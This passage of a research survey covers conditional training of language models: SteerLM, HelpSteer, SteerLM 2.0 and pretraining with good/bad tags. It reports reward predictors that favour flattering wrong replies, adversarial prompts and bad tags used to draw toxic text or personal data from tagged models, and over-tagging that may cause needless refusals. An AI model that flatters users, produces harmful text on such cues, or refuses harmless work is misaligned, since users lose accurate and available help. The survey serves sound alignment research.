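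((a − μ(y_t))/σ²) · ∇μ(y_t),

which moves the predicted reward towards a. The guidance level 1/σ² sets the strength of the nudge. No unlabelled image ever received a predicted label, so the experiment tests a frozen predictor and a requested score, but not training on predicted labels.

The experiment generated 100 images from the prompt "A nice photo" for each combination of five guidance levels from 25 to 400 and five requested scores from 1 to 16. Requesting a higher score raised the predicted reward, as intended, but also widened the gap between the predicted and true rewards. With other prompts, such as a cat with a glass of water, higher requested scores made the images more colourful and eventually damaged them.

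Some of this gap may come from a mismatch in the predictor's training data rather than from high requested rewards. The predictor was trained on tiny CIFAR-10 images in ten classes but then used to score Stable Diffusion's output. The requested reward also partly controls the strength of the guidance. When the predicted reward is near zero, requesting 16 at guidance level 25 steers the image as strongly as requesting 1 at level 400. Yuan and colleagues' examples of high-reward images had true rewards of at least 0.4, so a request of 16 is better understood as strong guidance than as a realistic target.

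Training only on measured rewards does not remove the error that comes from requesting a high reward. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) analyses reward-directed generation without a reward predictor. Its analysis does not need to assume a smooth reward function, but its bound still contains a distribution-shift factor that depends on the requested reward a. This is because the existing data and the requested samples have different distributions, whether the labels are measured or predicted. A later section covers how to choose the requested score for a language model.

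### How preference data depart from the theory

The assumption that both sets share a distribution is the first to fail, as it is for SteerLM, and the trace in E₁ can be used to estimate the effect. If the labelled examples have a hundredth of the variance of the requested ones in one of 16 directions, and the same variance in the others, the trace rises from 16 to 115. The bound on the predictor's error then becomes 2.7 times as large, even at an ordinary requested score. A handful of ratings of responses that vary in that direction would help more than thousands of further ratings of the kind already well covered.

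Linearity is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because it guarantees that enough ratings will correct the predictor. If people like longer replies up to a point and then get bored, no straight line fits, and the error persists however large N becomes. More ratings don't correct a consistent bias either. If raters tend to miss the arithmetic error in the business plan and enjoy the praise, the predictor will learn the same bias, and E₁ will still go to zero because the theory treats the average rating as the true reward.

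Human rating scales also have limits, whereas in the theory the reward can rise indefinitely, so every requested reward a describes some image, however rare. On a scale from 0 to 9, a request of 12 matches nothing a person has rated, and even a request of 9 is risky if the predictor rarely outputs 9. Disagreement among raters also may not look like Gaussian noise. If half the raters give a joke 9 and half give it 1, their ratings are not noisy measurements of a true score of 5.

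The theory's geometric assumptions fit text even less well than images. Whether a reply is good depends on the prompt, which the theory leaves out. Replies are also strings of tokens rather than points in a flat space, and there is no obvious way to measure how far a reply lies outside the data. A false claim in a fluent reply is also harder to spot than distortion in a colourful picture.

### Training on blanks instead

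Su and colleagues give unlabelled images a blank condition instead of using a predictor, so their method has no predictor errors. The method, label-augmented conditional diffusion, represents the blank condition as a vector b and each label k as b plus an offset φ_k. Training on any image updates the network and b, and training on a labelled image also updates the offset for its label. Estimating the offsets produces the N^(−1/2) term in the bound quoted earlier. Like E₁ in Yuan and colleagues' theory, this term shrinks only with more labelled examples.

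Su and colleagues also bound the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn the generated distribution into the real one. If the data have more than two dimensions and the unlabelled examples vastly outnumber the labelled ones, the blank method's bound shrinks faster than the bound for labelled-only training. In two dimensions the rate is the same, but unlabelled data can still help with a finite sample. On a two-dimensional dataset of four separate clusters, adding 2,000 unlabelled points to 200 labelled ones cut the Wasserstein distance by 35.6%. The gains on rings and spirals were smaller.

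On CIFAR-10, a model trained with 5,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled images reached a class-averaged FID of 10.09, against 8.44 for one trained with all 50,000 labels. The gain was smaller on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of landscapes and streets, where adding unlabelled images to 1,200 labelled ones lowered the figure from 23.51 to 18.69. When trained on the labelled photographs alone, the model generated scenes that closely resembled individual training photographs, and adding unlabelled ones made the scenes more varied. A model trained on only 1,200 images can easily copy them, and even unrated images can reduce this problem. For the image tests, Su and colleagues report the best FID reached during training, so these figures are all somewhat biased towards good results.

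All the labels in these experiments are classes, such as "bird" or "glacier", and every class has training examples. The error bounds average over the labels in the data, so they do not cover a request for something better than anything in the data. The theory also assumes that every label gives every possible image at least some minimum probability density. This assumption is odd for classes such as birds and trucks, but perhaps more reasonable for neighbouring quality levels, which overlap.

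Su and colleagues do not compare blanks with predicted labels, and they leave pseudo-labels from large language models to future work. A blank seems safer when the predictor is poor, because it adds no false rating. But if predicted labels were kept only where the predictor is reliable, the remaining labels would no longer be missing at random. The blanks would fall on responses that are hard to rate, and classifier-free guidance, which pushes generation away from what the blank condition has learned, would push it away from those responses.

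## SteerLM: a chat model trained on predicted attribute scores

SteerLM uses a predictor at every stage, while Su and colleagues use none. Dong and colleagues trained the SteerLM chat model on predicted labels, even for conversations that people had already rated. They then used the same frozen predictor to rate the chat model's own replies.

The Open Assistant ratings cover 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues kept seven and left out others such as hate speech and leaked personal information, which they always want at zero. One of their label strings looks like this:

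`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

The predictor learns to produce this string from the prompt and the reply. With cₜ for the t-th token of the string, its loss is

−Σₜ log q(cₜ | x, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁).

The chat model has the usual loss for a preference-conditioned model, −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where c is the whole string.

The condition is text, so it can hold seven ratings as easily as one, and nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh humour against helpfulness. The predictor produces the ratings in order, so its toxicity rating can depend on the quality rating it has just given.

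The main version of SteerLM used an NVIDIA language model with 43 billion parameters as the base for both the predictor and the chat model. A smaller version used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. In a conversation with several turns, each reply has its own label string, so a user can ask for a joke in one reply and a serious answer in the next.

### Replacing the human ratings

Dong and colleagues overwrote the human ratings because they consider crowdsourced ratings noisy. Some raters misread the instructions or lack the expertise to judge an answer, and some are stricter than others.

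A predictor can correct for uneven strictness among raters because its input is only the text, not who rated it. Suppose about half the raters give a certain kind of reply an 8 and the rest, who are stricter, give it a 6. The human labels then vary for reasons unrelated to the reply. The predictor gives similar replies similar labels, so the chat model trains on scores with a more consistent meaning. But because SteerLM uses hard labels, the predicted score would be whichever of 8 or 6 was slightly more common, not the average of 7.

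This works if strict and lenient raters are spread evenly over the data. If the strict ones rated most of the programming questions, the predictor would learn that programming answers are worse and would also score every programming answer in HH-RLHF lower. Noise from individual raters would become a consistent bias, which is harder to notice. Overwriting the raters' scores with hard labels also hides real disagreement among them.

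Keeping only the predictions also makes the predictor's errors harder to find. Where a human rating and a prediction differ widely, one of them is probably wrong, so reading those examples is a quick way to see where the predictor does badly. The human ratings are therefore worth keeping in a separate column, even if the chat model never trains on them.

The predictor had also trained on the conversations it was relabelling, for up to five passes, so it may have memorised some of the noise it was meant to remove. Dong and colleagues limited this memorisation by choosing the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. A safer method would be to split the rated data into parts and label each part with a predictor trained on the others.

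### Training on the model's own replies

After the first round of training, Dong and colleagues collected every combination of attribute values in the training data that had a quality of 9. They picked combinations at random as targets for the chat model, generated several replies to each training prompt, and rated the replies with the frozen predictor. They then trained the chat model again on its own replies, labelled with the predicted ratings. If the target quality was 9 but the predictor rated the reply 6, the reply was labelled 6 for training.

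The draw gave each combination the same chance, however rare it was in the data. For example, top quality with high violence came up as often as top quality with no violence. This makes the replies more varied, but many of them are unlike the crowdsourced text the predictor was trained to rate. The earlier argument for freezing the predictor relied on a fixed set of existing responses, which SteerLM no longer has from this step on.

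Even on familiar kinds of reply, the second round changes what the model learns. Assume soft labels and perfect training, as in the example of the business plan. After one round, the share of each reply among "good" ones is proportional to p(y|x) q(good|x,y). If the model samples from that distribution and trains on the predictor's labels again, the share becomes proportional to

p(y|x) · q(good|x,y)².

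A second round applies the predictor again, which strengthens its ranking of replies whether that ranking is right or wrong. If the predictor gives helpful replies an 80% chance of being good and flattering wrong ones a 50% chance, the second round raises the share of helpful replies from 61.5% to 71.9%, because the predictor overrates the flattering replies but still ranks them below the helpful ones. If it gave the flattering replies a 90% chance, the share of helpful replies would fall from 47% to 44%.

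*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compares alignment methods on dialogue, including a re-implementation of SteerLM and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The re-implemented SteerLM model moved far from its starting point. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is to a language model, became very large, while the DPO model's stayed moderate. This SteerLM differs from NVIDIA's, which learns mostly from existing datasets and samples its own replies only once, at the end, so the result is more a warning about the general approach than a finding about the original model.

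### The evaluation

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on the Vicuna benchmark, 80 standalone questions ranging from general knowledge to coding and role-play. GPT-4 scored each SteerLM answer alongside one from ChatGPT 3.5, giving both a score from 1 to 10. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores, since the order can affect them. The 43B SteerLM model's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's, and the 13B model's was 102.6%. The next best model, Guanaco 65B, reached 102.4%.

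For the 43B model, that is an average of 8.2 per answer against 7.9. ChatGPT 3.5's own total ranged from 617.75 to 665.25 depending on which model's answers GPT-4 read alongside ChatGPT's, a wider range than SteerLM's lead of 26.5 points. Dong and colleagues report that repeated evaluations of the same answers agreed to within 0.2%, so GPT-4 is consistent, but a different set of 80 questions could easily change the result by more than 0.2%.

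Twelve volunteers with a university education and a coding background also ranked the answers of SteerLM 43B, ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco 65B without knowing which model wrote which. Their rankings give SteerLM an expected win rate of 59% against ChatGPT 3.5. The Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses as in chess, were 1040 for SteerLM (95% interval 951–1126) and 981 for ChatGPT 3.5 (897–1070). People probably preferred SteerLM, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

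GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and SteerLM's averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT 3.5's 1,193. The resulting bias may be larger than Dong and colleagues think. SteerLM led ChatGPT 3.5 by 116 Elo points with GPT-4 as judge and by 59 with people, though this comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different groups of models. Dong and colleagues consider the bias slight because SteerLM's lead over its closest rival was 74 points with GPT-4 and 59 with people, but the closest rival was a different model each time.

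Even precise GPT-4 scores on the 80 questions would not show whether people agree with the predicted labels on HH-RLHF, which nobody checked against human ratings. A fluent answer with a factual error may get a high score if GPT-4 misses the error. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) caution about their own results in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that a judge weaker than the models it compares may not evaluate their answers adequately. Every request was also for maximum quality and helpfulness, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a request for quality 3 produces a reply that people would rate 3.

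Dong and colleagues varied the requested toxicity on 100 prompts that earlier testers had used to provoke harmful replies. The replies' average score from an automatic toxicity classifier was 0.063 when the requested toxicity was 0, and 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 when it was 3, 6 and 9. The average rose with the requested toxicity, but the increase was small for a change from one end of the scale to the other. The humour setting had a more abrupt effect. When asked for a joke, SteerLM produced one at humour 9 but replied that it didn't know any at 6 or below.

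### What each part of the training added

The ablations start from a model trained on Open Assistant without attributes and change the training step by step.

| Training | SteerLM's total | ChatGPT 3.5's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attributes | 528.50 | 663.50 | 79.7% |
| Human attribute ratings | 619.50 | 644.00 | 96.2% |
| Human ratings, only 3,400 top-quality samples | 634.75 | 646.75 | 98.1% |
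| Predicted ratings instead of human ones | 649.75 | 632.50 | 102.7% |
| HH-RLHF and a small dataset about the model's identity added | 646.00 | 623.25 | 103.7% |
| Second round on the model's own replies | 655.75 | 629.25 | 104.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from conditioning on ratings at all. Replacing human ratings with predicted ones adds another 4.6 points, which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that the predictor removes noise. That gain is measured against the run trained on only the 3,400 top samples. If the run with predicted ratings used all the conversations, as the final model did, it is fairer to compare it with the human-ratings run on all the conversations, which scored 96.2%. The gain is then 6.5 points.

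The evidence for rating unlabelled data is much weaker. Adding 348,600 conversations without human ratings raised the ratio by one point, but only because ChatGPT 3.5's total fell further than SteerLM's, which dropped from 649.75 to 646. The second round added half a point. In this experiment, the predictor was more useful for cleaning up existing ratings than for supplying missing ones, although 80 questions are too few to rule out a benefit from the extra data.

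### HelpSteer: better attributes for the same replies

Models trained with the Open Assistant attributes still made factual errors and were sometimes incoherent or long-winded. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) suspected that the attributes were part of the problem. In Open Assistant, humour correlated slightly negatively with quality (−0.10), and creativity correlated only modestly with it (0.34). They therefore had about 200 people rate 37,120 replies from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

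They also simplified the method. They replaced the predictor that generated its ratings as text with a regression model that outputs one number per attribute, because regression worked better. The new predictor had 13 billion parameters, compared with the chat model's 70 billion, and making it larger brought little benefit. They also dropped the second round of training because its gains were minimal, which is consistent with the half-point difference in the earlier ablation.

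Wang and colleagues trained only the predictor on HelpSteer's replies. They trained the chat model on Open Assistant replies, which lacked labels for correctness, coherence and other HelpSteer attributes, so the predictor supplied them. This experiment is cleaner than SteerLM's because they could train on the same prompts and replies with and without labels. They tested the models on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The chat model scored 6.29 without labels, 6.90 with the Open Assistant attributes, 7.36 with the HelpSteer attributes and 7.54 with both. An RLHF model trained on HH-RLHF scored 7.21 and used five times as much computation.

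Length may again explain part of the gain. The requests set verbosity to 4, and the model trained with labels gave answers twice as long as the model trained without them. But the labels also raised the score on TruthfulQA from 0.493 to 0.561. This test measures how much probability a model gives to true answers among fixed options, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot affect it. Human volunteers preferred the model to Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat in 57.5% of comparisons, although Llama 2's answers were longer.

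The individual attributes had different effects. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average reply length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Removing the correctness attribute lowered the MT Bench score to 6.92, the largest drop from removing any one attribute. Removing helpfulness also lowered the MT Bench score but raised TruthfulQA to 0.575, which suggests that asking for helpfulness can make replies somewhat less truthful.

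The seven or nine attributes are not as independent as they look. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.85 in HelpSteer, so a request for a very helpful answer with many errors matches little in the data. A value's meaning also depends on the dataset. Replies in HelpSteer2 are about three times as long as those in HelpSteer, and the HelpSteer2 paper reports that requesting a value of 2 for both complexity and verbosity gave better answers than requesting 4.

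### SteerLM 2.0

That successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), reduces noise in the ratings themselves. At least three people rated each of its 21,362 replies, and two more joined when the first three disagreed strongly. Agreement beyond chance on helpfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.791 after clearer guidelines, checks and filtering. The team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations. Some of those were careless, but discarding cases where people disagree also removes some genuine differences of opinion.

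Wang and colleagues then trained predictors of the same size on Open Assistant and the newer HelpSteer2 and tested them on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs with a known better reply. The predictor trained on Open Assistant picked the better reply in 91.3% of ordinary chat pairs, which contrast a bad reply with a good one. In the hard pairs, where a good reply is set against a better one, it was right only 59.2% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The predictor trained on HelpSteer2 got 80.3% of the hard pairs right. The original SteerLM had a different predictor, but if its strengths were similar, it could tell a 2 from an 8 and would have had trouble telling a 7 from a 9. That would be enough to explain the large gain from adding labels to a dataset of very uneven quality.

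Wang and colleagues point out that the original method trains on labelled examples but doesn't enforce that generated replies match the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0 trains the model directly toward the target derived earlier for averaged labels, which is proportional to p(y|x) q(c|x,y). The factor p(y|x) comes from a separate chat model trained without attributes. Since the regression predictor outputs a single number r (rescaled to between 0 and 1), they turn it into probabilities using a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r). A predicted score of 3 out of 4 then has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. Every reply with the same score gets the same spread, so the probabilities don't reflect the predictor's uncertainty about a particular reply.

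Training begins with a copy of the original SteerLM model, p₀. For each of 20,000 prompts, p₀ generates ten replies, and each reply gets two weights:

wᵢ = p(yᵢ|x) q(c|x,yᵢ) / p₀(yᵢ|x,c) and bᵢ = p_θ(yᵢ|x,c) / p₀(yᵢ|x,c).

Training scales each set of weights to sum to one, then raises the probability of replies for which wᵢ exceeds bᵢ and lowers it for the others. Suppose the two kinds of business-plan reply are equally common, the predictor is correct, and p₀ gives a helpful reply 61.5% of the time when asked for a good one. With one reply of each kind, the w weights are 0.71 for the helpful reply and 0.29 for the flattering one, while both b weights start at 0.5. Training makes the helpful reply more likely until the model produces it 80% of the time, when the two sets of weights match.

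Dividing by p₀ corrects for the model's tendency to produce some responses more often than others, so further rounds train toward the same target. This avoids counting the predictor's scores twice, which happens in the original second round. NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0* documentation describes additional rounds as optional, and the experiments used two. The target still includes the predictor's mistakes, and the predictor still has to score model-written text.

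SteerLM 2.0 scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on MT Bench but did not on Arena Hard or AlpacaEval. With Llama 3 70B as the base, the MT Bench scores were 7.96 for ordinary fine-tuning, 8.17 for the original SteerLM method, 8.28 for SteerLM 2.0 and 8.13 for RLHF. These scores are all somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult and mostly technical prompts, SteerLM 2.0 scored 39.1 and ordinary fine-tuning 39.6, a difference well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, SteerLM 2.0 scored 29.9 and ordinary fine-tuning 32.9. Because the training used a single set of requested attributes, aimed at good answers, these experiments do not test the main claim, that replies follow the requested values more closely.

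Conditioning also helped less when the training data were already good. The original method added 0.69 points on MT Bench when the chat model was trained on Open Assistant, but 0.21 when it was trained on a newer dataset written mostly by strong models. If nearly every reply is good, there are few differences in quality for the label to capture.

### What replaced it

By October 2024, NVIDIA's researchers had moved to other methods. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained chat models with DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms. The best of these, REINFORCE, raised Llama 3.1 70B's Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0. The comparison did not include SteerLM, so there is no direct evidence that it would have done worse. But DPO, which, like SteerLM, learned from existing replies, reached only about 53, which suggests that generating and scoring new replies during training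 was important. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 human comparisons instead of attribute ratings, again for RLHF.

NVIDIA's software has also moved away from SteerLM. In May 2024, *NeMo-Aligner*, NVIDIA's toolkit for this kind of training, listed SteerLM first among its methods, and the documentation for version 25.02 still covered both SteerLM and SteerLM 2.0. NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining the toolkit on 15 May 2025 and archived the code that November. As of August 2026, NVIDIA's overview of current training libraries lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt), but not SteerLM.

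The attribute predictor has stayed in use longer than the chat model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues call their regression-based reward models "SteerLM Regression" and recommend them for filtering training data, because their scores, unlike Bradley–Terry scores, are comparable across prompts. They got their best reward model by training a regression model and then training it further on comparisons. A model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly higher than the 92.4% for one that predicted all five attributes.

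Researchers still use SteerLM as a point of comparison. *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tunes a small chat model on 361,018 conversations with a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels in the prompt, and compares it with a model that learned to use such signals during pretraining. *ORBIT* (2026) uses HelpSteer's human ratings to test a method that steers several attributes at once by changing a model's internal activations, without conditional training.

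## Pretraining with good and bad tags from a fixed scorer

SteerLM's predictor supplied ratings for fine-tuning, after the chat model had already learned from a vast amount of unrated text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) moved the ratings into pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. Nobody had rated any of that text, so a fixed scorer supplies every label.

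### From scores to tags

The method splits each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. The scorer gives each segment a number, and a threshold turns the number into one of two tags, good or bad, which goes in front of the segment. Write the segments as y₁ … yₙ and their tags as c₁ … cₙ. Training then minimises the ordinary pretraining loss on the tagged text:

−Σᵢ [log p(cᵢ | c₁, y₁ … cᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁) + log p(yᵢ | c₁, y₁ … cᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)]

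The term for yᵢ is the usual loss of a preference-conditioned model, with the earlier text as the prompt. The term for cᵢ trains the model to predict the tags, which SteerLM's chat model does not have to do.

Korbak and colleagues start the model with a good tag to get good text. A model that can predict tags may still write a bad one after a heated sentence and then continue with bad text, so they set the probability of the bad tag to zero during generation. For prose, they also block the good tag, so only the opening has a tag in front of it. For code, they let the model write a good tag before each new line and delete the tags afterwards. They also left a random 1% of sentences untagged during training, which gave the model a little training on the blank condition. This slightly improved the model's general abilities and hardly changed how much unwanted text it wrote.

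They tried the method on three tasks, each with its own scorer.

| Task | Scorer | Learned or rule-based | Condition for the good tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | Detoxify | Learned from online comments that people had rated | Predicted chance of toxicity of at most 0.056% |
| Avoid personal information | Scrubadub | Mixed: patterns for items such as phone numbers, a learned model for names | No detections in the sentence |
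| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | pycodestyle | Rule-based | No violations on the line |

Only Detoxify is a reward predictor in the full sense, because it was trained on human ratings. Those ratings were of short comments, so Korbak and colleagues scored single sentences rather than whole documents. Scrubadub's learned part detects the names of people, places and organisations, so a sentence about Isaac Newton's birthplace would presumably get a bad tag, though it reveals nothing private. Pycodestyle has little room for error, because it checks code against PEP8, which is itself a set of written rules.

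The toxicity cut-off is so strict that only about 5% of sentences got the good tag. The bad tag therefore covers most harmless text as well as threats and insults.

### What the tags changed

The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The text came from the Pile, a large mixed collection, or from Python files on GitHub. Besides the tags, which they call conditional training, Korbak and colleagues tried four other ways of using the same scores:

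- Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the rest until the token budget runs out.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in a bad segment instead of raising it.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies a segment's loss by exp(R/β), where R is its score, so that better segments count for more.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a learned estimate of the expected score.

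With ordinary pretraining, the average toxicity score of text written without a prompt was 0.0141. With tags it was 0.0011, about a thirteenth of that, and it was still falling when training stopped. Filtering beat the tags only on Python style. It reduced general ability more than any other method did on both Python style and personal information. The two regression methods barely improved on ordinary pretraining.

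The scorers that assigned the tags also produced all of these scores. This hardly matters for Python style. For toxicity, however, an insult that Detoxify misses counts as clean in both training and testing, and no people rated the output. The drop in toxicity scores therefore shows that the model's output closely tracks Detoxify's scoring, but it is weaker evidence that readers would find the text less offensive.

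The models trained on tagged prose kept their general ability. They were slightly more accurate than ordinary models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 after fine-tuning and the personal-information model 72.5, against 72.1 for ordinary pretraining, which is within the variation between runs. For code, the scorer rewarded tidy lines rather than working programs. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated Python works, the tagged model did worse than the ordinary one, and three of the other methods matched or beat it.

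Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write prompts meant to draw out unwanted text, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary models', but they kept rising from round to round with no sign of levelling off. For toxicity, the worst single prompt drew an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. For personal information, the tagged model did worse on this measure, with 0.058 detections per character against the ordinary model's 0.036. The prompt that produced this result was a list of email addresses.

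The position of the tag may have made these attacks easier. The good tag came before the attacker's prompt, not between the prompt and the response. In training, a good tag almost never preceded an insult, so the tag and the text contradicted each other. A tag placed directly before the response might work better.

Finally, Korbak and colleagues compared tagging throughout training with the usual approach, in which feedback comes only at the end. They took ordinary models that had completed half or nine-tenths of their training and used the scores for the rest. On personal information, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when feedback began halfway and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Under attack, the fine-tuned model was as bad after one round as the model trained with tags throughout was after ten.

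This is decent evidence for starting early, with two reservations. Adding the new tags to a finished model disrupted it for about 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. And Korbak and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because they could not get competitive results from it, so the experiment doesn't compare tags with well-tuned RLHF.

### Tagging and filtering

Suppose a forum thread contains a vicious insult followed by a patient, well-informed reply. A filter that works on whole documents may throw out the entire thread, including the reply. Tagging keeps both and puts a bad tag before the insult and a good tag before the reply. The model learns vocabulary and facts from both, and it also learns what a good answer to an insult looks like, because the insult is in the context.

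Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering could even make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They tested 1.7-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning them on harmless maths problems. A model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and one pretrained only on the safest part of that text complied with 43.8%. Their explanation is that a model with no experience of unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

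When the unwanted thing is knowledge, though, tagging is not enough, because a model still learns a weapon recipe that carries a bad tag. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they removed individual medical tokens from the training of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. An ordinary model could match its performance on medical text with less than a 7,000th of the computation, compared with about a 30th when whole documents were filtered out.

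The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model, the opposite of what Maini and colleagues' result would suggest, but the two experiments removed different kinds of data. It seems reasonable to tag rude or badly written text and to filter out instructions that the model should never be able to give anyone.

Scoring errors also have different effects in filtering and tagging. When a filter misses a harmful passage, the model learns from it, and a stricter filter throws away more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if the cut-off is strict enough and there is plenty of compute for pretraining. A strict cut-off loses less with tags, because the model still learns something from a harmless sentence tagged as bad. This is why Korbak and colleagues could give the good tag to only one sentence in twenty.

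### Asking for bad text

An obvious objection is that the bad tag can be used to make a model trained this way behave badly. When the researchers tried the bad tag on their toxicity models, the models tended to write toxic text. The researchers replied that the tag covered about 95% of sentences, so the text it produces is not always bad.

A simple calculation gives the reply more support than it first appears to have. Let m be the average toxicity score of all the training sentences. If 95% of them have the bad tag, the average under that tag can be at most m/0.95, about 5% above m. Given the bad tag, a model that learned its target exactly would therefore write text hardly more toxic than an ordinary model's. But this depends on the cut-off. If the tag marked only the worst 1% of sentences, and those accounted for half of all the toxicity, the average under the tag would be 50 times m.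 For personal information and Python style, every bad segment contains at least one detection, so conditioning on the bad tag targets violations much more directly.

A developer could delete the bad tag from the vocabulary before release, or block the corresponding direction in the model's activations. Either would stop a user from simply typing the tag, but the model would still retain what it learned from the bad text, and someone with a copy of the weights could probably recover it with some fine-tuning.

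The prompt can also have the same effect as a tag. *Steerable by Design* explains that a model without a tag has to infer one from the text so far, so whoever writes the text controls which label the model infers. A page of abuse makes the bad label likely even if it has been removed from the vocabulary. Supplying the label should make this inference unnecessary, but in practice the tag is in the same stream as the text, and everything else in that stream can weaken its effect.

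*Steerable by Design* addresses this problem by giving the labels a separate channel. A separate network reads the labels and passes the result to the language model, and nothing the language model reads or writes can change them. The paper replaces the two tags with 844 features of the coming text, each set to on, off or unspecified. These features come from an existing model's internal activations, not from human preferences. Training also splices together pieces of different documents, so the earlier text is a poor guide to what comes next and the model has to rely on the features. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated steering by prompts or activations in comparable models. This protects whoever controls the channel from whoever writes the text, but it gives no protection if the person controlling the channel wants harmful output.

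### Larger models and less suitable scorers

Maini and colleagues used a single tag for potentially unsafe content and no good tag. They scored the text with two classifiers, one of them trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, and used the higher score to miss as little unsafe text as possible. In each unsafe passage, they inserted the tag at random positions amounting to 5% of its length. During generation, the procedure keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. The prompt therefore doesn't need to contain the tag.

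After the maths fine-tuning, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests if the tag was used in pretraining, and about 30% if it was introduced only in fine-tuning. This agrees with the earlier result, in a model more than ten times as large, but the tag was only one of several changes. Maini and colleagues also rewrote unsafe text with explanations of its risks and added examples of refusals and moral lessons, which by themselves lowered the figure from 38.8% to 20.0%. They say only that the comparison model had standard pretraining. If it lacked the rewritten data, that difference explains some of the gap between 8% and 30%.

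Over-tagging could plausibly teach a model to refuse harmless requests. The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics found none.

The largest experiments label documents for quality rather than safety. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a fixed language model to grade documents on a general rubric, then put one of five labels, from low to high, in front of each document. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with labels only on the mathematics and code, averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 without labels. These benchmarks have their own correct answers, so unlike the toxicity scores, they can show whether the scorer rewards the wrong thing. In a related run, the labelled model did no better than an ordinary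 one when it received no label at test time, so the gain came from being able to request good text.

The method also helped a 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens, but less consistently. Further training on mathematics from the 18-trillion-token checkpoint lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 77.6 to 66.1 without labels and to 69.6 with them, so the extra training hurt even with labels. On code, the labels raised the HumanEval score by 10.3 points but lowered the score on MBPP, another programming test, from 60.0 to 55.3.

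Cui and colleagues attribute several weak results to the grader. When they continued training an early version of the smaller model, labelling every document gave almost the same average score as labelling only the 15% that was mathematics and code (53.2 against 53.1). But the MATH score was only 39.8 with every document labelled, no better than without labels, compared with 51.6 when only the 15% was labelled. Labelling every document did better on one elementary maths test, probably because the test's training problems were in the data. Cui and colleagues think the grades on ordinary web pages were noisy and diluted the useful ones.

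The other weakness was the rubric, which covers qualities such as writing style and educational value but not whether a program runs. When the model was conditioned on written critiques instead of labels, its MBPP score fell from 49.6 to 47.5, and Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to this mismatch. Korbak and colleagues had much the same problem when they trained a model to write tidy Python.

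Other results on quality scores are mixed. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that quality scores did not noticeably speed up pretraining in runs of 100 billion tokens, whereas each document's web address did. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores do help if they are fine-grained enough. Both results concern how fast a model learns, so they don't show how well its output matches a requested score.

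At least one major developer uses something of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among its safety measures, alongside dataset filtering, but does not describe the method or report a separate result for it.

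## Conditioning on a judge's scores and choosing the score to request

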